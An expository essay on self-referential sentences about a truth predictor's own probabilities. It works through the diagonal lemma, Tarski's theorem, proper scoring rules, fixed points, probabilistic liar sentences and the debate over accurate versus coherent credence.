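# Sentences about a predictor's own outputs, and how to label them

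## Truth, self-reference and prediction: the background

A truth predictor is a procedure that takes a sentence and returns a probability that the sentence is true. The sentences are mathematical and belong to a formal language, which has fixed symbols and grammar. A label is the truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false, used to score a prediction or train the predictor. For ordinary sentences, the label doesn't depend on the prediction. But a rich enough language also contains sentences about the predictor's own probabilities, and for these the label and the prediction can depend on each other. Logicians encountered the same difficulty with the word "true" long before anyone trained a predictor. Their tools, and a few from forecasting theory, are the starting point.

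### Labels for ordinary arithmetic

The sentence "7 + 5 = 12" has label 1. "91 is prime" has label 0, because 91 = 7 × 13. "The number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ is even" also has a label, which a finite count would reveal, but no existing computer could finish that count. A predictor with no better information should answer about 1/2, and a trainer cannot supply the label.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, is harder to settle. One counterexample would refute it, but checking a finite number of cases cannot confirm it, and nobody knows whether it is true. Even so, course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that its truth conditions are clear, since it is true if no counterexample exists and false if one does.

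A trainer who cannot check cases can look for a proof instead, and a proof needs axioms. For the natural numbers these are usually the axioms of Peano arithmetic, which govern addition, multiplication and induction. They leave some statements undecided, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives Goodstein's theorem as a natural example. The theorem concerns sequences that start from a number written in base 2, exponents included. The second term comes from replacing every 2 by a 3 and subtracting 1. The third comes from writing the result in base 3, replacing every 3 by a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it grows for an astronomically long time before it comes down. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, with methods stronger than Peano arithmetic, that every such sequence reaches 0,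 and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. The right label for the theorem is therefore 1, but a trainer who searched only for proofs in Peano arithmetic would never find one.

The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Goodstein's theorem is accepted as true even though one set of axioms cannot prove it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no indication of whether the continuum hypothesis is true, false or without a truth value. It is therefore unclear whether any label exists for it.

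Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to every consistent system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise. Each such system has a sentence in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove, so choosing better axioms does not remove the problem.

### Gödel coding and the diagonal lemma

Gödel's proof depends on assigning a number to every expression, so that sentences about numbers can also be read as sentences about sentences. In the scheme described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, each symbol first gets its own number. For example, "0" gets 1, the successor mark "′" (which turns 0 into 0′, the name of one) gets 2, and "=" gets 5. The code for a string of symbols is the product of the successive primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, each raised to the number of the corresponding symbol. The symbols in "0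 = 0" have the numbers 1, 5 and 1, so the sentence's code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

Decoding works because every number greater than 1 factors into primes in only one way. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², so its exponents give the string 1, 2, which decodes to the expression 0′. The details of the scheme do not matter so long as a machine can both encode and decode. We write ⌜D⌝ for the code of a sentence D.

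Grammar now turns into arithmetic. "Is a formula", "is the negation of" and "is a proof of" all become properties of numbers or relations between them, and the formal language can express them. The diagonal lemma exploits this. Let F be a consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, and let A(x) be any formula with one free variable x, that is, one blank for a number. Then there is a sentence D for which F proves

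D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

A diagonal sentence is a sentence D that is true exactly when its own code has the property A. The construction follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* and takes four steps.

1. Filling a blank is mechanical. Given the code u of a formula with one blank, and a number n, a machine can compute the code of the sentence that results from putting n in the blank. Arithmetic can express this operation, so there is a formula S(u, n, y) that holds exactly when y is the code of the result.
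2. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y [A(y) ∧ S(x, x, y)]. In words: putting the number x into the formula whose code is x gives a sentence whose code has property A.
3. B(x) is itself a formula with one blank, so it has a code. Call the code k, put k into the blank, and let D be the result, B(k). Written out, D is ∃y [A(y) ∧ S(k, k, y)].
4. The only y that satisfies S(k, k, y) is the code of the sentence obtained by putting k into the formula with code k. That sentence is B(k), which is D. F can prove this, so F proves that D is equivalent to A(⌜D⌝).

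English allows the same trick with quotation in place of coding, as in the sentence *Writing the following phrase and then its quotation gives a sentence with an even code: "Writing the following phrase and then its quotation gives a sentence with an even code:"*. Anyone who writes the phrase and then its quotation ends up with this same sentence.

The formal counterpart takes A(x) to be "x is even", or ∃z (x = z + z). The lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "⌜D⌝ is even". Under the coding above, every code has a factor of 2, so D is true and its label is 1. If A(x) is "x is odd" instead, the lemma gives a false sentence, whose label is 0. Neither sentence is paradoxical, so self-reference alone is not enough to produce a paradox.

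The word "self-reference" can mislead in two ways. First, D does not contain its own name. *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* observes that such a sentence refers to itself by description, as the one formula that results from a certain construction. Second, the lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) are provably equivalent, so they must have the same truth value but need not have the same meaning. This second point doesn't affect labelling, because a label records only the truth value.

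Many logicians find the proof of the diagonal lemma easy to check but hard to understand. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (Salehi, 2020) collects several of their complaints, including Vann McGee's remark about a rabbit out of a hat. The proof is short and works for any A(x). If A(x) is "F does not prove the sentence with code x", the result is Gödel's undecided sentence.

### The liar and Tarski's theorem

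The liar is the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are as it describes, so it is true. The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true." It can be called true or false without contradiction, but nothing determines which it is.

Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, traced the liar to a condition that any definition of truth ought to meet. The sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and an adequate definition should yield the matching equivalence for every sentence of the language. In symbols, with Tr(x) for "the sentence with code x is true", the demand is

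Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A, for every sentence A.

Suppose that F proves all these equivalences for some formula Tr(x) in its language. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬Tr(x), gives a liar sentence λ for which F proves λ ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝). But F also proves λ ↔ Tr(⌜λ⌝), since this is one of the equivalences. So F proves Tr(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝), and F is inconsistent. Therefore no consistent theory of this kind has such a formula, which is Tarski's undefinability theorem.

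With truth in place of proof, the same argument shows that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. Salehi shows that this result is equivalent to the diagonal lemma stated in terms of truth. The less familiar direction, from the result to the lemma, has a short proof. If no formula defines truth, then for any formula Ψ(x), ¬Ψ(x) does not define it, so some sentence θ differs in truth value from ¬Ψ(⌜θ⌝). Since there are only two truth values, θ has the same truth value as Ψ(⌜θ⌝).

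Arithmetic can express any computable procedure, so for any computable truth predictor there is an arithmetical formula that expresses "the predictor gives the sentence with code x a probability above 1/2". By Tarski's theorem, that formula does not pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Every computable predictor, however much computing power it has, therefore gives some true arithmetical sentence a probability of 1/2 or less, or some false one a probability above 1/2.

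Given ordinary logic, the theorem rules out a truth predicate for a whole language inside that same language. Tarski called a language "semantically closed" if it has names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them and for which all the equivalences hold. He thought we could either give up such languages or change the laws of logic, and he considered the second option hardly worth discussing.

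A stronger language, the metalanguage, can still define truth for a weaker one. Set theory, for example, can define truth for arithmetic, although it cannot define truth for set theory. A language can also define truth for some of its own sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* describes a result of Azriel Levy, who sorted the sentences of set theory into levels of complexity and found, for each level, a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences of that level. The levels are not closed under negation, so the liar sentence built from one of these formulas falls outside the level that the formula covers and produces no contradiction. Tarski's theorem also does not cover predicates that are only approximately correct, or that report a degree of belief instead of classifying sentences as true or false.

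### Coherence, calibration and scoring

Degrees of belief need standards of their own. A probability function P on sentences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability over logically related sentences. It gives probability 1 to whatever the axioms prove and 0 to whatever they refute, and for any two sentences A and B it satisfies

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

It follows that P(A) + P(not A) = 1 and that provably equivalent sentences get the same probability. Suppose a predictor gives Goldbach's conjecture 0.5 and its negation 0.6. Someone who bets at those rates will pay 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if the conjecture is true and 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it is false. The two tickets cost 1.1 together and exactly one of them pays, so the bettor loses 0.1 whether or not the conjecture is true.

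Full coherence is a strict requirement. The axioms settle whether the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ is even, so a coherent predictor must answer 0 or 1, and the sensible answer of 1/2 is strictly incoherent. Coherence also doesn't guarantee truth. Goodstein's theorem is true, but Peano arithmetic does not decide it, so a function can be coherent with the Peano axioms and give the theorem probability 0.

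A predictor is calibrated if 70% of the sentences to which it gives probability 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other probability. A predictor can be perfectly calibrated on a set of sentences and still be incoherent and nearly useless. For example, 25 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are prime, so a predictor that gives 0.25 to each of the hundred sentences "n is prime" is perfectly calibrated on them.

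A scoring rule grades each forecast against its label. The squared loss, or Brier loss, of a forecast p with label y is (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the sentence is true and 0.64 if it is false. Now suppose that the forecaster's real degree of belief is q = 0.7. The expected loss of reporting 0.8 is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22. Reporting 0.7 has expected loss 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and reporting 1 has expected loss 0.3. In general

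q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. A scoring rule with this feature, that a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting its true belief, is proper. Not every plausible rule qualifies. Under the absolute loss |p − y|, a forecaster with belief 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.3 by reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The derivation for the squared loss holds q still while p varies. In other words, it assumes that the report has no effect on the outcome.

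Proper scores also reward predictions for being informative, which calibration does not. The predictor that answers 0.25 a hundred times has an average squared loss of 0.1875. A second predictor uses the last digit, giving 23/40 to the forty numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, of which 23 are prime, and 1/30 to the other sixty, of which only 2 and 5 are prime. Both predictors are calibrated, but the second has an average loss of about 0.117.

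### Three fixed-point theorems

A fixed point of a function f is a value p with f(p) = p. Here p is a number or a list of numbers. (Logicians also call the diagonal lemma the fixed-point lemma, because the sentence D is equivalent to A applied to D's own code, which makes D the fixed point.) When the outcome depends on the prediction, a correct prediction is a fixed point of the function that takes each prediction to the outcome it produces. Three theorems give conditions under which a fixed point exists.

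By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous function from a nonempty, closed, bounded, convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself has at least one fixed point. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.) For a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself, the graph starts on or above the diagonal line y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. The function 1 − p meets it at 1/2. Continuity is necessary because a function that jumps can miss the line. For example, the function equal to 1 for p below 1/2, and to 0 from 1/2 upwards, has no fixed point. A continuous function can also have more than one fixed point, as p² does at 0 and 1.

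Kakutani's theorem allows for jumps by letting the map return a set of values at each point. A fixed point is then a p that belongs to its own set, F(p). The domain must meet the same conditions as in Brouwer's theorem, each set F(p) must be non-empty and convex, and the map must have a closed graph, which means that if points pₙ approach p, and values chosen from F(pₙ) approach v, then v belongs to F(p). The jumping function becomes such a map if F(1/2) is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and 1/2 is then a fixed point. Convexity is essential because if F(1/2) contained only the endpoints 0 and 1, the graph would still be closed but there would be no fixed point. The theorem extends to suitable infinite-dimensional spaces, which is useful because a probability function on all the sentences of a language has infinitely many coordinates, one for each sentence.

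Banach's theorem requires the function to be a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed factor below 1. The space must also be complete, meaning that every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Under these conditions, there is exactly one fixed point, and applying the function repeatedly leads to it from any starting point. For example, the function 0.3 + 0.5p halves every distance, and applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on towards 0.6. The function 1 − p preserves distances, so Banach's theorem does not apply to it. Brouwer's theorem still guarantees a fixed point, which is 1/2, but applying the function repeatedly from 0.2 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2.

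## Sentences whose label depends on the prediction

The sentence "7 + 5 = 12" has label 1 whether the predictor answers 0.9 or 0.1, but the label of the probabilistic liar with threshold 0.3 depends on the answer. The liar is a sentence equivalent to "the predictor gives this sentence a probability below 0.3", so it is true if the predictor answers 0.1 and false if it answers 0.9. By the diagonal lemma, such a sentence exists for any computable predictor. A sentence's response function f maps each possible answer p to the label that would result or, where chance plays a part, to the probability that the label is 1. For "7 + 5 = 12", f(p) = 1 for every p.

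A given program has only one output on a given sentence. The other values of f describe what would hold for a different program that answered p, and for the liar sentence built for that program.

Forecasting theorists use the same function for predictions that change the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write f(p) for an expert's belief about the outcome after predicting p. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, writes φ for the function from a prediction to the resulting true probability. In both settings the accurate predictions are the fixed points of this function. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites 1954 papers by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon for this idea. It defines a self-defeating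 prophecy as a forecast that causes itself to be incorrect and, following Merton (1949), a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that causes itself to be correct. In these settings the prediction affects the outcome causally, whereas the link is logical for a mathematical sentence about a program's output, because the sentence's truth value varies with that output.

### Sorting sentences by their fixed points

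If chance plays no part, f takes only the values 0 and 1, so a fixed point can only be 0 or 1. We can therefore classify a sentence using just f(0) and f(1), which have four possible combinations.

| f(0) | f(1) | Correct predictions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | "The predictor gives this sentence exactly 0.4" |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | "The predictor gives this sentence a probability other than 0.4" |
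| 1 | 0 | none | Probabilistic liar |
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | Probabilistic truth-teller |

Each of the two sentences about 0.4 refers to its own probability but still has exactly one correct prediction. An answer of exactly 0.4 reverses each sentence's label but is not a correct prediction for either.

The liar has no correct prediction for any threshold c above 0 and up to 1. An answer of 0 is below c, which makes the sentence true, and an answer of 1 is not below c, which makes it false. Any answer between 0 and 1 differs from both possible labels.

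The probabilistic truth-teller with threshold c is equivalent to "the predictor gives this sentence a probability above c". If 0 ≤ c < 1, an answer of 0 makes the sentence false and an answer of 1 makes it true, so both answers are correct and have zero loss, and no fact about numbers favours either.

Fixed points strictly between 0 and 1 require randomness. Suppose someone draws a number r at random between 0 and 1 after the predictor has answered, and the sentence is "the predictor gives this sentence a probability below r". If the predictor answers p, the chance that r exceeds p is 1 − p, so f(p) = 1 − p. The only fixed point is 1/2. If the predictor answers 1/2, the probability that the sentence is true is also 1/2.

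A graded response can also have several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Each of these three forecasts would be accurate once published. A forecast of 0.3 would not, because it leads to a run with probability 0.246.

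The liar has no fixed point because its response function jumps at c. *FixDT*, an essay on a decision theory in which agents choose among fixed points, smooths the liar with threshold 1/2 by replacing the jump with a steep continuous fall from 1 to 0. This version has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The essay treats continuity as a limit on how precisely an agent knows its own beliefs, so the smoothed function only approximates the sentence's actual response.

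### Other predictions, and loops

Some sentences about the predictor cause no trouble, such as "The predictor gives '91 is prime' a probability below 0.1." To label this sentence, a trainer runs the predictor on "91 is prime" and compares the resulting probability with 0.1. The prediction for the longer sentence doesn't affect the label, so the sentence's response function is constant. Given enough time, the predictor can also find the label by first running its own program on the shorter sentence.

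Such sentences can still be hard to predict. *Logical Induction* (2016) studies a computable predictor that revises its probabilities day by day. The paper considers the sentence "the predictor gives φ a probability above 0.7 on day n" for a particular φ and n. Whether the predictor gets this sentence right on day n depends on whether it has learned by then how the sentence relates to φ and to its own program.

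The same problem arises again when a chain of such references leads back to its start. Let A be the sentence "the predictor gives B a probability below 0.5", and let B be equivalent to "the predictor gives A a probability above 0.5". We can construct this pair with the ordinary diagonal lemma. For any sentence with code x, let s(x) be the code of the sentence "the predictor gives the sentence with code x a probability below 0.5". A machine can compute s(x) from x. Applying the lemma to "the predictor gives the sentence with code s(x) a probability above 0.5" yields B, and A is the sentence with code s(⌜B⌝).

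A correct pair of predictions (a, b) on A and B would have to consist of zeros and ones, so there are four candidates.

- (1, 1) makes A false and B true, so the labels are (0, 1).
- (0, 1) makes both false, so the labels are (0, 0).
- (0, 0) makes A true and B false, so the labels are (1, 0).
- (1, 0) makes both true, so the labels are (1, 1).

Each pair leads to the next and the fourth leads back to the first, so none is correct. Yet once we fix the prediction for one sentence, the other has a definite label. Changing one word removes the contradiction. If both sentences contain "above", then (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both correct. If both contain "below", then (0, 1) and (1, 0) are. A trainer who checked each sentence separately for self-reference would find nothing wrong with A, since it mentions only B.

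### Computable predictors and ideal predictors

If a predictor is computable and always halts, it cannot answer the liar correctly, but the liar still has a correct label.

Suppose the predictor is a program that halts on every sentence and outputs a fraction. Its liar sentence L is then a statement about a finite computation, so a trainer can label it by running the program on L and comparing the output with c. A formal theory can do the same by proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses theories with terms that stand for computations. Such a theory proves that each term evaluates to its correct value and to no other. If c is 0.3 and the program outputs 0.3 on L, the theory proves this and so refutes L. Unlike Gödel's undecided sentence, L always has either a proof or a refutation. A contradiction arises only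 if we also assume that the program answers L correctly.

The halting condition matters because a program that ran forever on L would never assign L a probability, let alone one below c. L would then be false, but nobody could learn this by waiting for the output.

The trainer also needs the equivalence between L and the claim about its probability to be true, and provability does not always guarantee that. Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, show how to build counterexamples. Their construction starts with a consistent theory T that has a false theorem φ. One example of such a theory is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. For any property Δ, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to "φ if and only if ψ has Δ". Since T proves φ, T also proves that ψ is equivalent to "ψ has Δ". But φ is false,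 so ψ is true exactly when it lacks Δ. If Δ is "gets a probability below c", a trainer who trusted T would take ψ for a liar and label it 1 after a low prediction. The right label is 0, because ψ is in effect a truth-teller. The trainer avoids this mistake by using a theory whose theorems are all true.

With an ideal predictor, some sentences have no consistent label. Let P be a function that gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one, and suppose that the language has a symbol for P. Let L be equivalent to "P(L) is below c". If L is true, then P(L) = 1, which is not below c, so L is false. If L is false, then P(L) = 0, which is below c, so L is true. L therefore has no consistent label, and no such P exists. This is Tarski's argument with a probability in place of the word "true". A program avoids the contradiction because its output may be wrong, so the output can be computed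 first and then determine the label. For the ideal predictor, the label must also determine the output, and no pair of values meets both conditions.

Even a weaker requirement on P rules out 0 and 1 for some sentences. A comment under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about probability functions that describe themselves, considers a P that only has to be right about its own values. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.5". If P(G) = 0, then P must assign probability 1 to "P(G) is below 0.5", so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, then P must assign probability 0 to "P(G) is below 0.5", so P(G) = 0. Both cases are contradictory, so only values between 0 and 1 remain possible.

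### The cost of the liar

A computable predictor must give some answer, so we can ask which answer gives the smallest loss. Under the squared loss, an answer p at or above c makes the liar false and gives a loss of p², which is smallest at p = c, where it equals c². An answer below c makes the liar true and gives a loss of (1 − p)². This loss falls towards (1 − c)² as p rises towards c, but never reaches it, because at c the label changes to 0.

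| Threshold c | Loss at p = c | Limit of the loss from below c | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.3, and the sentence is false |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5, and the sentence is false |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | none; answers just below 0.8 come closest |

For c = 0.3, an answer of 0.29 makes the sentence true and gives a loss of 0.5041, while 0.3 makes it false and gives a loss of 0.09. For c = 0.8, an answer of 0.79 gives a loss of 0.0441 and 0.799 gives about 0.0404, but 0.8 gives 0.64. No answer is best in this second case, because any answer below 0.8 can be improved by moving it closer to 0.8. A predictor that rounds to three decimals has a best answer, 0.799, so the lack of one in general matters little in practice.

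A threshold of 0.5 gives the largest minimum loss, 0.25, which is also the loss from answering 1/2 to any sentence. The minimum loss shrinks as the threshold c approaches 0 or 1. With c = 0.01, for example, a confident answer of 0.01 makes the sentence false and gives a loss of only 0.0001, though no answer is exactly right.

For c = 0.3, the best answer is not an honest report of belief. Anyone who sees that the predictor has answered 0.3 can conclude that the sentence is false and should give it probability 0. But an answer of 0 makes the sentence true and gives a loss of 1, the maximum. The squared loss rewards honest reports only when the report does not affect the outcome, and here it does. Other proper rules have the same problem. Under the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an answer of 0.3 has a loss of about 0.36 and an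 answer of 0 has infinite loss.

A predictor can also minimize its loss without being calibrated. If it answers 0.3 to a thousand different liars with threshold 0.3, it gets the lowest possible loss on each one. But none of the thousand sentences is true, and calibration would require about three hundred of them to be.

### More computing power and more data

More computing power would eventually settle whether the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ is even, but it would not remove the loss on the liar. The table of losses applies to any number the predictor outputs, however it arrived at that number, even if it has a complete description of f.

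One example is a predictor that looks for proofs. Let F be a consistent theory that represents computations. Given a sentence, the predictor spends T steps searching for a proof or a refutation in F. It answers 1 if it finds a proof, 0 if it finds a refutation, and 0.3 if it finds neither. Let L be the predictor's liar sentence with threshold 0.3.

1. Suppose that the search finds a proof of L. The predictor then answers 1. F can trace this finite run, so F proves that the answer is 1 and hence that L is false. F would prove both L and its negation, which contradicts its consistency.
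2. Suppose that the search finds a refutation of L. The predictor then answers 0, and by tracing the run F proves that L is true. This again contradicts the consistency of F.
3. So the search finds neither, however large T is. The predictor answers 0.3, and L is false.

Once the run is over, F refutes L by tracing the run and confirming the answer 0.3. But the predictor's own search cannot reach a refutation within its T steps.

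Raising T produces a new program. If T is raised enough, the new program can find the refutation of the old L and correctly answer 0, because the old L is about a different program. But the new program has its own liar sentence, and the same three steps apply to it. A predictor could instead try to compute its own answer to L before giving it. To do so, it would have to run its program on L, which would begin by running the program on L again, so it would never answer.

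More data does not help, for a related reason. Suppose a trainer collects a million liars with threshold 0.3, together with the labels they had when the predictor answered 0.3. All the labels are 0. A predictor that learned from them to answer 0 would make the next such sentence true. The data are accurate, but they only show what happens when the predictor answers 0.3.

### Why an outside observer can do better

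A person who runs the predictor on L and reads the output can easily label L. *Logical Induction* points out that liar sentences about the predictor's probability on day n are easy to decide after that day for anyone with enough computing power to calculate that probability precisely enough. The observer does not have to be cleverer than the predictor, but must have its output and be able to use it without changing it.

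Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point about one reasoner at two times. Let χ be equivalent to "my later self gives χ a probability below p". If the earlier self learns that the later self will give χ a probability above p, then χ is false, and the earlier self should give it a probability near 0. The earlier self therefore does better on this sentence than the later one, despite having had less time to think. They use this case to explain why a good reasoner with exact access to its later self's probabilities should not defer to them on every sentence.

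They also describe a friend with a high-precision brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". At 10am the friend reads the scanner and knows the answer. But if the friend tells you at 9:59 that "the claim is going to be true" and you believe it, your probability rises above 80% and the claim turns out false. The friend's advantage depends on keeping the label from you until your probability is fixed.

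So a predictor can recognise a better prediction but be unable to adopt it. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, discuss a person who knows that a set of degrees of belief is more accurate than her own, but who would become less accurate by adopting it. Similarly, a predictor that has answered 0.3 to its liar may have enough information to conclude that the label is 0. But if it had answered 0, the label would have been 1.

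The observer's advantage is also relative. If the observer is another computable predictor, it has a liar sentence too, and each predictor may be able to label the other's liar sentence correctly while failing on its own.

### How rare such sentences are

Any language suited to ordinary number theory contains liars for every computable predictor. To express a liar, a language needs names for its own sentences, a way to compare fractions and a way to describe the predictor's computation. It does not need a word for "probability" or "predictor". Lajevardi and Salehi carry out their constructions over Robinson's arithmetic, which has basic axioms for addition and multiplication but not induction, and this is enough for the diagonal lemma.

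A weaker language, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, can avoid such sentences. A machine can decide every sentence of that language, so some computable predictor is right about all of them, and the language cannot contain a liar for that predictor. However, the language cannot express most of number theory.

Length is a more practical obstacle, because a sentence of pure arithmetic has to describe the program it is about. Writing out a neural network's billions of parameters would make the sentence far too long to fit in the network's input. A shorter description may exist, such as the training procedure with its data and random seed, but it could still be very long. If the language has a symbol for the predictor, the liar needs only a few lines. Anyone using such a language can produce liars mechanically, with any threshold and in any number.

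They can also turn up by accident. Someone who wants only a routine statistic may end a list of eleven sentences with "The predictor gives a probability above 0.5 to at most five of the sentences on this list." Suppose the predictor gives exactly five of the other ten sentences a probability above 0.5. If it gives the last sentence 0.5 or less, the total is five and the sentence is true. If it gives the last sentence more than 0.5, the total is six and the sentence is false. The sentence is then a liar. But if the predictor rates only four of the others above 0.5, the last sentence is true whatever probability it gets, and if the predictor rates six of them above 0.5, the last sentence is false whatever probability it gets. Nobody could tell which case holds from the sentence alone, because that depends on the predictor's probabilities for the other ten.

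Software that uses the predictor's answers can also produce such sentences. Suppose that a database of conjectures sends every entry to which the predictor assigns a probability below 0.3 to a slow proof search, and that entry 5,000 is "the database sends entry 5,000 to the proof search". This sentence is a liar with threshold 0.3, although it doesn't mention probability. Such coincidences may well be uncommon among textbook theorems, but they become more likely as trainers generate large numbers of sentences about programs and as more of those programs call the predictor.

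Outside mathematics, a sentence's label can depend on the prediction without any coincidence of wording. For example, "the bank will suffer a run" refers neither to itself nor to any forecast, and its response function varies with the prediction only because depositors read the forecast in the newspaper.

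## Accurate belief against coherent belief

A predictor gets the lowest possible loss on its liar with threshold 0.5 by answering 0.5. That answer makes the liar false and its negation true, so the most accurate answer to the negation is 1, but coherence requires 0.5. Philosophers debate the same conflict in human degrees of belief, which they call credences. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie used it to argue that a rational person's credences must sometimes break the laws of probability.

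### Caie's argument

Accuracy usually favours coherence. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in Goldbach's conjecture and 0.6 in its negation. Whether or not the conjecture is true, her total squared error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With credence 0.5 in each, her error would be 0.5 either way, so she can tell without knowing any number theory that she should change her credences. Philosophers call this way of arguing for norms of belief epistemic utility theory, or accuracy-first epistemology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*.

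The comparison assumes that the facts don't depend on which credences she adopts. Caie drops this assumption. Campbell-Moore (2016) sets out Caie's argument in *Self-Referential Probability*, and we can break it into three premises.

1. Rational credences minimise inaccuracy, and the inaccuracy that counts is what a person would have if she adopted the credences in question.
2. Some sentences are true just when a person's own credence in them is below one half.
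3. For such a sentence and its negation, the credences with the least inaccuracy, counted in this way, do not add up to 1.

The second premise does not depend on the diagonal lemma. In an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from Hilary Greaves, an insecure boss will promote Alice only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice cannot hide how confident she is, so she will get the promotion exactly if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5. Campbell-Moore (2015) argues in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* that banning such sentences from a formal language also has a drawback. She imagines a candidate for Prime Minister who announces that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says that day. If he wins, he has made a claim about his own credence in that remark, although its wording doesn't show this.

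For the third premise, let L be equivalent to "my credence in L is below 0.5".

| Credence in L | Credence in not-L | L is | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | true | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0 | true | 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The smallest possible error on L alone is 0.25, at a credence of 0.5, as for any liar with that threshold. L is false at that credence, so a credence of 1 in not-L adds no error, and the pair (0.5, 1) has the smallest total error, 0.25. Coherent credences have equal errors on L and not-L, so the best coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5), with a total error of 0.5.

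Caie's other argument doesn't use accuracy. It assumes that a rational person can tell which side of 0.5 her credences lie on. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, states the condition exactly. If her credence in a sentence is at least 0.5, she must have credence above 0.5 that it is at least 0.5, and if it is below 0.5, she must have credence above 0.5 that it is below 0.5. No coherent person can meet this condition for L. If her credence in L is at least 0.5, her credence in not-L must be above 0.5, so the two add up to more than 1. If her credence in L is below 0.5, it must also be above 0.5, which is impossible. The pair (0.5, 1) does meet the condition, because she is certain that her credence in L is at least 0.5, and it is.

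### Campbell-Moore's reply

Campbell-Moore published a reply to Caie in 2015 and developed it into the second half of her 2016 thesis. She accepts the calculation but disputes the second half of the first premise, that a person should count the inaccuracy they would have if they adopted the credences. She begins by working out what else this claim implies.

If L is changed slightly so that it is true when her credence in it is at most 0.5, her most accurate credence is exactly 0.5, which makes the sentence true. If she knew her own credence, she would be certain of the sentence, but the most accurate credence is only 0.5. So giving up coherence does not guarantee that accurate credences fit with self-knowledge.

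Another example pairs L with a trivially equivalent sentence such as "L and L". The most accurate credences are 0.5 in L and 0 in "L and L". If credences don't have to lie between 0 and 1, the most accurate one can even be negative. For example, suppose a sentence is true just when the predictor's credence in it is strictly between −1/4 and 1/2. A credence of −1/4 makes the sentence false and has a squared error of 1/16, while every credence from 0 to 1 has a squared error of at least 1/4.

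The best credences also depend on the score. Campbell-Moore's thesis contains a sentence δ that is true if the credence in δ is at most 0.5, or if it is at most 0.55 and the credence in not-δ is at least 0.2. Under the squared loss, the best pair of credences in δ and not-δ is (0.55, 0.2), with a total loss of 0.2425 against 0.25 for (0.5, 0). Under the logarithmic loss, (0.5, 0) is better, with a total of about 0.69 against 0.82. Both scores are proper, and for ordinary sentences both lead to the requirement that credences be coherent.

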